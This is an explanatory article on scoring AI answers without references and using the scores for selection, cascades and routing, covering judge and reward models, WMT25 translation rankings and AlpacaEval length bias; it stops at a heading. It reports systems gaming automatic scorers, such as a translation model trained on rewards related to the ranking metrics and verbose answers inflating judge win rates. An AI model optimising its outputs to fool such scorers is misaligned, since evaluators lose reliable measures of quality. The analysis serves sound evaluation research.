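# Estimating the quality of AI answers without a reference, and using the estimates to select and route

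## What it means to judge an answer without a reference

Reference-free quality estimation means scoring a language model's answer without a correct answer to compare it with. Machine translation researchers have worked on the problem since the 2000s, and *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys the same idea in summarisation, dialogue, image captioning and story writing. Developers now use such scores to choose which of several answers to show a user, to decide whether a cheap model's answer is good enough, and to choose which model to send a question to.

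Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep part of the deposit over a worn carpet, and wants a letter to send. A benchmark question would come with a reference, meaning a correct or human-written answer, and a program could measure how close the chatbot's answer was to it. Nobody has written a reference for this tenant's question. Even if a lawyer had, a good letter might share few words with the lawyer's. Ito and colleagues list this mismatch in wording as a drawback of references, along with their cost.

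A quality estimator therefore takes two inputs, the query $x$ and the answer $y$, and returns a score $s(x,y)$. The letter still has a true quality, which a housing lawyer could judge. For other queries, an answer key or a test suite could establish the answer's quality. The estimator is good to the extent that its scores track the results of such checks, which come too late or are never done.

### Where the scores come from

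The simplest estimators use surface features such as the answer's length, its formatting, and whether it contains a stock refusal. They take almost no compute but are easy to fool, since padding makes an answer longer without making it better. Judge models often reward length too, which is known as length bias. For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning is a similar signal that takes no extra compute, though *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no fixed scale.

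A confidence score comes from the answering model itself. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, compare several versions. Response probability averages the probabilities that the model gave to each token (word or piece of a word) as it wrote, using a geometric mean so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

$$\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1 \dots y_{i-1}, x)\right]^{1/n}$$

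For stated confidence, the system asks the model to rate its answer, say from 0 to 100. For P(True), the system asks the model to reply 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, then uses the probability the model assigns to replying 1 as the score.

Agreement among samples requires no assessment of any single answer. The system puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness, and returns the most frequent final answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this majority vote for reasoning problems. If the samples end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the vote returns

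$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

and the winner's share of the votes can double as a confidence score. The hope is that correct lines of reasoning end in the same place while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per question, voting took Google's PaLM-540B, a large model of its day, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school arithmetic problems of the GSM8K benchmark.

Voting needs final answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for tasks like writing a letter to a landlord. In *Smoothie*, Guha, Chen and colleagues instead convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and give high scores to models whose answers lie close to the rest. Choosing among five small models this way gave 75.0% accuracy on a mixture of three tasks, compared with 65.4% for a random choice.

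A reward model is a model that developers train to give an answer a number. The training data are usually pairs of answers to one query, with a mark on the answer that a person, or sometimes another model, preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give the standard recipe, which rests on a 1952 model of preferences by Bradley and Terry. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

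$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ for the preferred answer in each pair, and $P$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. A single reward is therefore not a probability of being correct, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step before rewards are used for routing or as a safety filter. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one query, but not to the rewards for another query, also leaves the training loss unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore doesn't make rewards comparable across queries, though they may be comparable for other reasons.

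A judge model is a general language model prompted to score an answer or pick the better of two. Changing only the prompt adapts it to almost any task. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) argues that any reference-free metric, including a judge, amounts to one text-generating model marking another. Such a metric favours models similar to the one it uses and can mark down better texts, including human ones. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) collects later evidence that judge models favour their own answers, are swayed by the order of the answers, and misrank answers to questions they cannot solve themselves.

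A verifier is a trained model or an ordinary program that decides whether an answer is correct, or points to its errors. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes trained verifiers as successful in mathematics and code, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Confusingly, the word is also used for models that check answers against a known correct answer, such as the one presented in *CompassVerifier* (2025). That model grades with a reference, so it is not an estimator of quality without one.

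### What exists when the system decides

In selection, several answers to the query already exist and the system returns the one with the highest score. The chatbot might write four letters and show the tenant one. Only the order of the scores within that query matters. (Smoothie's developers call their method routing because the candidates come from different models, but all the answers exist before it chooses, so it is selection.)

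A cascade judges a single answer. After a cheap model writes a tenant's letter, for example, the system either keeps the letter or pays for an attempt by a stronger model. In the simplest design, it compares the letter's score with the same threshold it would use for a tax question, so scores have to mean roughly the same thing across queries. Translation services have worked this way for years. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), quality estimates are commonly used to decide whether to accept a machine translation or pass it on for correction.

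A router must predict how well each available model would answer a query before any answer exists, using only the query and some information about the models. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) calls this prediction an ex-ante estimate and the score of a finished answer a post-hoc estimate. The paper argues that a cascade helps only if the post-hoc estimate is much more informative than the ex-ante one. Otherwise, the system might as well go straight to the most suitable model.

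The difference can be large. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, Dekoninck and colleagues let the cascade check each attempted fix against the benchmark's own tests, which amounts to a perfect post-hoc estimate. With ten models, their cascade scored 53.2 on a combined measure of quality and cost, while routing scored 40.5, the same as mixing models without considering the query. But few estimators are perfect, and on question-answering benchmarks where they had only noisy estimates from token probabilities, their best method gained at most 1.2 points over the alternatives.

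### Measuring an estimator

Researchers usually check a scoring method by computing the correlation between its scores and the true quality of many answers. A correlation of 1 means that quality and score rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Researchers often pool all answers to all queries. Translation researchers distinguish this pooled correlation from one that first groups translations by source sentence, and *Ties Matter* (2023) reports that their annual evaluation campaign has switched between the two methods.

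Rank accuracy measures how often the better of two answers to the same query gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. With larger sets, the measure can be how often the best answer gets the highest score. RewardBench 2 does this with one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Results on pairs do not necessarily carry over to larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judge models lost accuracy when they had to pick the one sound piece of research work from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives.

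A score is calibrated if it can be taken at face value as a probability, so about 80% of the answers with a confidence near 80% should be right. To compute the expected calibration error, we group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Confidence is harder to interpret for long answers. Hsu and colleagues repeat a point from earlier work that 80% confidence in a long text could mean an 80% chance that it is entirely right, or certainty that it is 80% right.

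Agreement among a model's samples can be a badly calibrated measure of confidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models (2025). On GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. A cascade that accepted any answer with at least 80% agreement would have accepted all of these wrong answers. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less, but the model was right slightly more often.

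The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, measures only how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scores' scale. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two answers will usually belong to different queries.

### Four answers

Take an easy query and a hard one, with two answers each.

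| Query | Answer | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 9 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | 2 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 3 |

The correlation across all four answers is about 0.95, which most people who validate estimators would consider very good. But when the system uses the scores to select answers, it picks B over A and D over C, and both times it returns the worse answer. The answers it returns have an average quality of 0.5, compared with an expected 0.55 from choosing at random.

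A cascade with a threshold of 5 does well with the same scores. It keeps either answer to the easy query and passes the hard query to the stronger model, which is right as long as that model can do better on it. The high correlation came from the difference between the queries, and that difference is useful to a cascade.

The opposite failure is also possible. If A and B score 2 and 1, and C and D score 9 and 8, selection is right both times, but the overall correlation is about −0.95, and a cascade would keep the bad answers and replace the good ones. The Bradley–Terry loss does not penalise this pattern, because the better answer in each pair scores one point higher.

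Real estimators are less extreme, but the pattern in the table is common. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores' correlation with stored quality labels (themselves a stand-in for true quality) was 0.47 overall and 0.27 within prompts. The answer GPT-5 scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time. Choosing answers by these scores achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over a random pick.

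Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the quality labels and 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores. Ties also hurt selection, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same one in 67% of pairs. Asking it to compare two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs, but the advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget. Recalibrating the scores of five judge models improved their overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on selection, which makes sense because stretching a scale cannot change the order of two answers on it.

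Selection by a judge can still work well. On a smaller sample, the newer GPT-5.2 reached a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69% of the possible gain. Landesberg considers overall correlation a reasonable measure for comparing whole systems across many prompts.

*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) examined a deliberately useless estimator that scores a translation from the source sentence alone, without seeing the translation. On English–German data, its overall correlation with human ratings was 0.262, higher than the 0.229 of CometKiwi, a serious quality estimator. It achieved this because some sentences are harder to translate than others. Among translations of the same sentence, its correlation was 0.000, since it gave them all the same score.

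A perfectly calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 on every easy question and 0.05 on every hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and with equal numbers of both kinds its AUROC is also 0.95, yet all its answers to a given question get the same score.

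Their experiments with nine models showed the same pattern. The best-calibrated method, a stated yes-or-no confidence, ranked the right answer above a wrong one to the same question only 52% of the time, compared with 62% for P(True), and was the least useful for weighting votes. Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 with a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. Its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the model's stated confidence, but its AUROC within a question was only about 0.65, and picking answers by its score did about as well as a majority vote.

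Choosing the answer with the highest score also selects for the estimator's errors, even when its rank accuracy is decent. The score is true quality plus an error, $s = q + e$, so the top answer may have a high $q$, a high $e$, or some of both. If two letters are equally good and the estimator overrates one of them, the overrated letter is always chosen. A larger set of candidates gives more chances for a large error to turn up. With enough selection, this can become overoptimisation, where the scores keep rising while true quality falls. Deutsch and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a system can do this kind of search by optimising a reference-free metric while it produces its output. They advised researchers to use such metrics to diagnose models, not to measure progress in translation or summarisation.

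## Translation: the system that led the automatic ranking at WMT25

Translation developers have since done much of what Deutsch and colleagues warned about, and the results are visible in the yearly contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The contest gives research groups and companies the same unseen texts to translate, ranks the translations automatically, and has people rate many of them. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but the human raters mostly preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

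### Human ratings and the programs that predict them

WMT's human ratings serve as the measure of true quality here, and they come in two forms. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks every error in a passage, labels its type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and rates it minor or major. The translator gives no overall score. Instead, a formula adds up the errors, generally counting −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). For example, a passage with two minor errors and one major error scores −7.

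Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error types. The rater marks minor and major errors, then sets a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"), with 33 for "flawed" and 66 for "good". WMT25 used MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, and ESA for the other 14 language pairs that people rated.

Even careful raters can disagree a lot. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), all the raters for a language scored a shared set of translations. Their scores on that set had a correlation of 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.28 for Japanese and 0.17 for Maasai. Untrained raters are worse still. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large MQM study, found that some automatic metrics can outperform crowd workers.

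COMETKiwi is a learned scorer that takes a source text and a translation and outputs a number. Its developers trained a multilingual language model with about half a billion parameters on human ratings from past WMT contests. MetricX, from Google, predicts an error score, so lower is better. Recent versions work with or without a reference, as does XCOMET, a relative of COMETKiwi. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes the 2025 version of MetricX, which builds on a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family.

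GEMBA is a judge model with a translation prompt. WMT25 used a version called GEMBA-ESA, which prompts a general model such as GPT-4.1 to look for errors and then give a score from 0 to 100, as an ESA rater would. AutoMQM, a Google method from 2023, instead prompts the model to list errors with their MQM types and severities, then uses a formula to turn the list into a score. Judging translations this way no longer takes a huge model. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues used open models with under 30 billion parameters to produce scores, MQM errors, corrections and a full rewrite in a single pass. At the system level, these models correlated better with human ratings than traditional learned metrics did.

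How well these estimators work depends on the task. In the comparison by Lavie and colleagues, judge models were best at telling which of two whole systems was better. But the top three metrics for telling which of two translations of the same passage was better were YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which all need a reference. One of them, chrF, does little more than count the character sequences that a translation shares with the reference. Lavie and colleagues call the result surprising and have no full explanation for it. It is a problem for selection, which has to choose between translations of the same passage without a reference.

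### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Reranking is best-of-N for translation. The system samples $N$ translations, scores each with something like COMETKiwi, and returns the one with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, makes it possible to select with a metric that needs a reference. The other candidates stand in for it. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $M(x, y, y')$ is the metric's score for translation $y$ of source $x$ with $y'$ as the reference, the system returns

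$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(x, y, y')$$

Suppose seven of ten candidates translate "bank" as a place that holds money and three as the side of a river. Each of the seven is similar to more of the other candidates, so the method will probably choose one of them. If $M$ were 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, the formula would reduce to the majority vote of Wang and colleagues. A metric like COMET gives partial credit instead, so the method works even when no two texts match exactly. It requires more scoring than reranking, because 20 candidates need 380 comparisons with one another instead of 20 scores.

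Eleven teams at WMT25 reported using MBR, and nine reported using quality estimation separately. Many of the systems had therefore already picked their translations with metrics similar to those used to rank them.

### The 2025 ranking

WMT25 had 60 systems, too many for people to rate in every language, so the organisers built an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. AutoRank usually combined five metrics. Two of them, MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL and XCOMET-XL, compared each translation with a human reference. The other three used only the source and the translation: CometKiwi-XL (a larger version of COMETKiwi) and two GEMBA-ESA judges, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on Cohere's Command A.

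To put the metrics on one scale, the organisers took each system's average score $x_s^{(m)}$ on metric $m$, subtracted the median system's score, and divided by the gap between the best system and the 25th percentile:

$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \text{median}^{(m)}}{Q_{100}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}}$$

The automatic ranking averaged $z$ over the metrics and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Using the 25th percentile keeps one very bad system from pushing the other systems' scores close together.

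The organisers made exceptions for three languages. Italian had no human reference, so its ranking used none. They dropped CometKiwi-XL and ran MetricX and XCOMET in their reference-free modes. Nobody had shown that the learned metrics work for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so for those languages the organisers used only chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts shared words.

Shy, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Tencent's Hunyuan, led the automatic ranking for every language pair except the one with Bhojpuri. Human raters put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group of systems for 14 of 16 pairs, though in four of those the human translation ranked higher. Shy's position in the human ranking varied widely. In the table, entries whose scores did not differ significantly share a range of ranks, and the human translation, where there was one, counts as an entry.

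| From English into | Shy, automatic rank | Shy, human rank | Shy, human score | Gemini, human score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Korean (MQM) | 1 | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Chinese | 1 | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Russian | 1 | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |
| Bhojpuri | 21 | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

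Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the way Tencent trained Shy may explain the gap. Tencent used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the ones that score above the group's average. The scores came from XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in AutoRank, and from GEMBA running on the model DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five metrics were therefore closely related to the metrics used to train Shy. The organisers had added GEMBA partly to reduce the advantage of systems that rerank, but some entrants had already used it as a reward.

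This explanation is plausible, but the contest included no version of Shy trained without those rewards, so its results can't confirm the explanation or rule it out. In Maasai, Shy also led on chrF++, which was not part of the reward as the organisers describe it, yet people scored its translations 4.8 out of 100. The highest score they gave was 9.8, for Gemini.

A second pair of systems offers a rough comparison. CommandA-WMT adds preference tuning and MBR to Command A, and people rated both systems in eight language pairs. AutoRank ranked CommandA-WMT higher in all eight. People agreed in six, including Czech, where the human score rose from 76.4 to 82.6. For Egyptian Arabic, the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. Optimisation seems to have improved the translations in most languages and made them much worse in one, where AutoRank still showed an improvement.

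Many systems translated poorly into Egyptian Arabic. Human raters gave GPT-4.1 a score of 77.0, close to the human translation's 78.5, but they scored nine of the 18 systems below 4. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of Egyptian. They expect quality estimation metrics to miss this kind of error, because such metrics usually get no label for the target language. CometKiwi-XL, for example, gets no information about which variety of Arabic was requested. Since so many systems scored so low, a shared fault like this seems more likely than one specific to Shy's training.

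*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for each metric, which show where the error went undetected. CometKiwi-XL, MetricX and XCOMET all put Shy well ahead of GPT-4.1, even though MetricX and XCOMET had a reference to compare with. The GEMBA prompt did name the target language, and the GPT-4.1 judge correctly put Shy, at 75.0, below Gemini at 84.5 and GPT-4.1 itself at 84.1. But 75 is far too high for translations that people rated at 3.2, and the other metrics outweighed the judges in the average.

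AutoRank overrated Shy by ranking it first, but Shy was still a strong system for its size. It won 10 language pairs in WMT25's constrained category, more than any other entrant. That category was limited to models with openly released weights and at most 20 billion parameters. For Chinese, people rated Shy above Gemini.

### Metric interference

Much the same thing had happened at WMT24, where a version of the translation model Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR came first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not with human raters. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), some of whom had developed Tower-v2 at the company Unbabel, studied the problem in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call it metric interference, which occurs when developers use a metric, or a relative of it, both to build a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when they use the metric to pick the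 output, as in MBR, and indirect when they use it in training or to choose training data.

In their main experiment they sampled 20 candidates per passage from the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 and chose among them by MBR. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. These are results for English–Chinese, where the effects were strongest:

| Method | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
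|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics that use a reference. Each score was highest when that metric was used to choose the translations, and fell slightly when the other was used. The table gives no good reason to believe that people prefer the new system over 90% of the time, which is what a rise of more than one COMET point would ordinarily mean. But the fall in chrF and BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse, since both measure overlap with one reference and a good translation can use other words.

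Passages whose chrF did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores in this way, though less, so evaluating with a related metric does not solve the problem. Compared with human ratings from WMT24, COMET also overstated the advantage of the Tower system that had used it.

Indirect interference looked milder. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples selected by different estimators from a pool of 10 million. Each estimator tended to give higher scores to the model trained on its own selections. But compared with random selection, filtering with COMETKiwi also raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. That looks like a real improvement, though it doesn't show which filter is best.

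The proposed correction, MINTADJUST, replaces the inflated score with a prediction. A random forest (an average of many small decision trees) learns to predict the COMET score from the chrF, COMETKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores, using translations that were chosen without using any metric. It then predicts the COMET score for the Tower system that used COMET from that system's other four scores. If the system's COMET score is unusually high but its other scores are ordinary, the predicted score is ordinary too.

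They tested it on 11 language pairs from WMT24 with soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a statistical test gives a $p$-value for the hypothesis that people prefer $i$, written $p^h_{ij}$, and another for the metric, $p^m_{ij}$. The measure is the average of

$$1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|$$

so a metric does well if it favours the same systems as people do with about the same certainty. Plain COMET scored 0.8277 and MINTADJUST scored 0.8278, which is no improvement at all. When the comparison covered only strong systems, the figures were 0.6775 and 0.6846. The correction did better with other inputs, reaching 0.8512 when all of them were metrics that use references. With only reference-free metrics as inputs it scored 0.8199, which is below uncorrected COMET. So far, then, the repair needs references to be of much use. It also cannot fix an error that all its input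 metrics share, and in the Egyptian Arabic case the learned metrics all leaned the same way.

### Is a quality estimator just another translator?

The argument of Deutsch and colleagues from 2022 goes deeper than any single bad metric. Take a reference-free scorer $s(x,y)$ and imagine a translator that searches every possible text and returns the one with the highest score:

$$t(x) = \arg\max_y s(x,y)$$

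No other translator, however good, can score higher than $t$ on this scorer. If $t$ makes mistakes, a person who avoids them will score lower, or at best the same. The scorer thus contains a translator, so it favours systems that resemble $t$. On this view, reference-free scores cannot measure progress past the level of $t$.

At WMT25, one of the two GEMBA judges probably underrated a human translation. Command A gave the human translation for Icelandic 15 points less than the other judge, GPT-4.1, did. Human raters put that translation alone in first place, about 10 points above Gemini. Kocmi and colleagues think Command A may be systematically underrating it, since its developers had not optimised the model for Icelandic. A judge can also be right to give a human translation a low score, as human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them.

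*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) raises a similar worry about a newer judge. The judge's scores for the human entries might mean that it scores polished work higher than first drafts. They might also mean that it does not penalise translations that stay close to the source's structure, as edited machine output does, but does penalise the freer choices of someone translating from scratch.

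If the argument ruled out selection as well as measurement, reranking with a reference-free scorer should not help much once people judge the results. It does help. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, sampled up to 1,024 translations of each passage from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and picked one with COMETKiwi. Four bilingual raters then gave ESA scores to 50 English–Japanese passages per model size:

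| Model size | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference scored 73.5. Fifty passages is a small sample (without reranking, the 7-billion model scored slightly below the 3-billion one), but all five model sizes improved, and the smaller ones gained most. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell, which is another reason not to give too much weight to the falling chrF in the MBR experiment. People rated only the smallest and largest numbers of candidates, so a number in between might have done as well as 1,024 or better.

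Other human evaluations had similar results. Pombal and colleagues cite four papers from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations chosen by MBR and similar methods to those from ordinary decoding. Human evaluation also confirmed the gains from Direct Quality Optimization, a method in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* that trains a translation model on a quality estimator's preferences.

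I think the two sides are compatible, because a scorer can be worse at translating than the system whose output it scores and still be useful, as long as it usually identifies the weaker candidates.

Selection also limits the damage, because every candidate still comes from the translation model, and a decent model rarely produces the strange texts that the scorer would wrongly rate highly. Training removes that limit because it changes the model. When Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that trains a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a larger COMETKiwi as its only reward, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all five metrics they reported for English–Chinese.

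The limit also fails when the translation model itself is bad. In Icelandic, every Qwen model except the largest often produced garbled text with stray Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, COMETKiwi's top choices scored steadily higher on the learned metrics, but their BLEU and chrF++ scores dropped sharply. Even the learned metrics that used a reference failed to detect the mixing of languages.

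Only the argument's advice about measurement still holds. When a system has used a score to choose its output, that score and related scores are poor evidence of how much the output improved.

### Changes at WMT26

In 2025, people rated only the systems that AutoRank selected, and the rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A system that AutoRank underrated could therefore miss the human evaluation that might have corrected its rank. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) planned to have people rate every system, with progressively fewer samples from the weaker ones as ratings came in. They also moved to a contrastive form of ESA, the subject of *Contrastive ESA* (2026), in which a rater evaluates several translations at once. This suits the study of selection because raters make the same comparison as a reranker.

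Some entrants also moved towards comparing candidates directly. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes using judge models to compare candidates in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, and return the overall winner. In offline tests on WMT25 data, this clearly beat scoring each candidate separately, which fits Landesberg's finding that direct comparison can recover more of the possible gain.

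Judges have also replaced learned scorers in evaluation. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate its translation model without references. Deutsch and colleagues advised against this use, although the judge is now far stronger than anything they could test. Judges don't have to be frontier models. The findings paper on automatic evaluation listed on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

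The 2026 contest also added a task in which an estimator decides whether a translation can be released without anyone checking it. WMT26 counts a passage as error-free if human raters marked no errors in it and gave it at least 85 out of 100. Estimators may not use references. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland (2026) describes one entry, a very cheap judge designed for this task and for ordinary score prediction.

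Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because error-free passages are likely to be rare. The organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. With $TP$ and $TN$ for correct acceptances and rejections, and $FP$ and $FN$ for wrong ones, it is

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

If 10 of 100 passages are error-free, a program that rejects every passage is right 90% of the time but useless, and its coefficient is 0 by convention. An estimator that accepts 10 passages, six of them correctly, is right 92% of the time, only slightly more often, but its coefficient is 0.56. Four of the 10 passages it accepts would still be published with errors.

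One of the official baselines applies a threshold to a reference-free COMET score, as a simple cascade does. The organisers say their cutoff of 85 depends on how raters used the scale, and they warn against applying it to scores from elsewhere without checking.

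## Length and completeness as signs of quality: the AlpacaEval correction

A source text largely fixes the length of its translation, but a chatbot can answer an open question in two lines or two pages. The length of such an answer carries some information about its quality, since a fuller answer may cover a case that a shorter one leaves out. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested the rule "the longer answer is better" on three collections of answer pairs. The rule picked the preferred answer 55.7% of the time when people had compared the answers, 59.6% when the preference came from upvotes on the forum Stack Exchange, and 63.1% on dialogues that a model had written to be helpful or unhelpful. On the first collection, a trained reward model reached only 61.5%, so the length rule's gain over guessing (50%) was about half the model's.

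*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits a judge's preference into two parts. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. In controlled experiments, length affected judge models' preferences through information mass. That would explain why length indicates quality on many queries but not when the extra information is wrong or irrelevant.

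*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about images tended to choose the more informative answer. That habit was misleading in 32% of the original test pairs, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers changed the mix so that it was misleading in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance.

People also prefer longer answers, so a judge model is biased toward length only to the extent that its preference exceeds theirs. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that GPT-4o-mini's preference for length was 11.3 points above people's and Llama-3.3-70B's was 9.9 points above. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about two points below.

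### AlpacaEval and the effect of one sentence

AlpacaEval, introduced in 2023, became a popular way to compare chatbots without waiting for human votes. The model under test and a baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge model compares the two answers, presented in random order, and gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge. The baseline's answers are not references, because nobody has established that they are right, and a better model is supposed to beat them.

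AlpacaEval's original developers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length because, in the data they analysed, people showed a similar preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how, once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's preference for length more than human readers would have allowed.

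To measure this, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as they could while still giving the necessary information. For each prompt, the table gives the win rate before and after the correction described below.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
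| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50 with the standard prompt because it is compared with itself. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed its score to 22.9 when the sentence asked for concise answers and 64.3 when it asked for verbose ones. Claude 2.1 scored far below GPT-4 Turbo when both had the standard prompt, but higher when Claude was asked to be verbose and GPT-4 Turbo to be concise.

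### The length-controlled win rate

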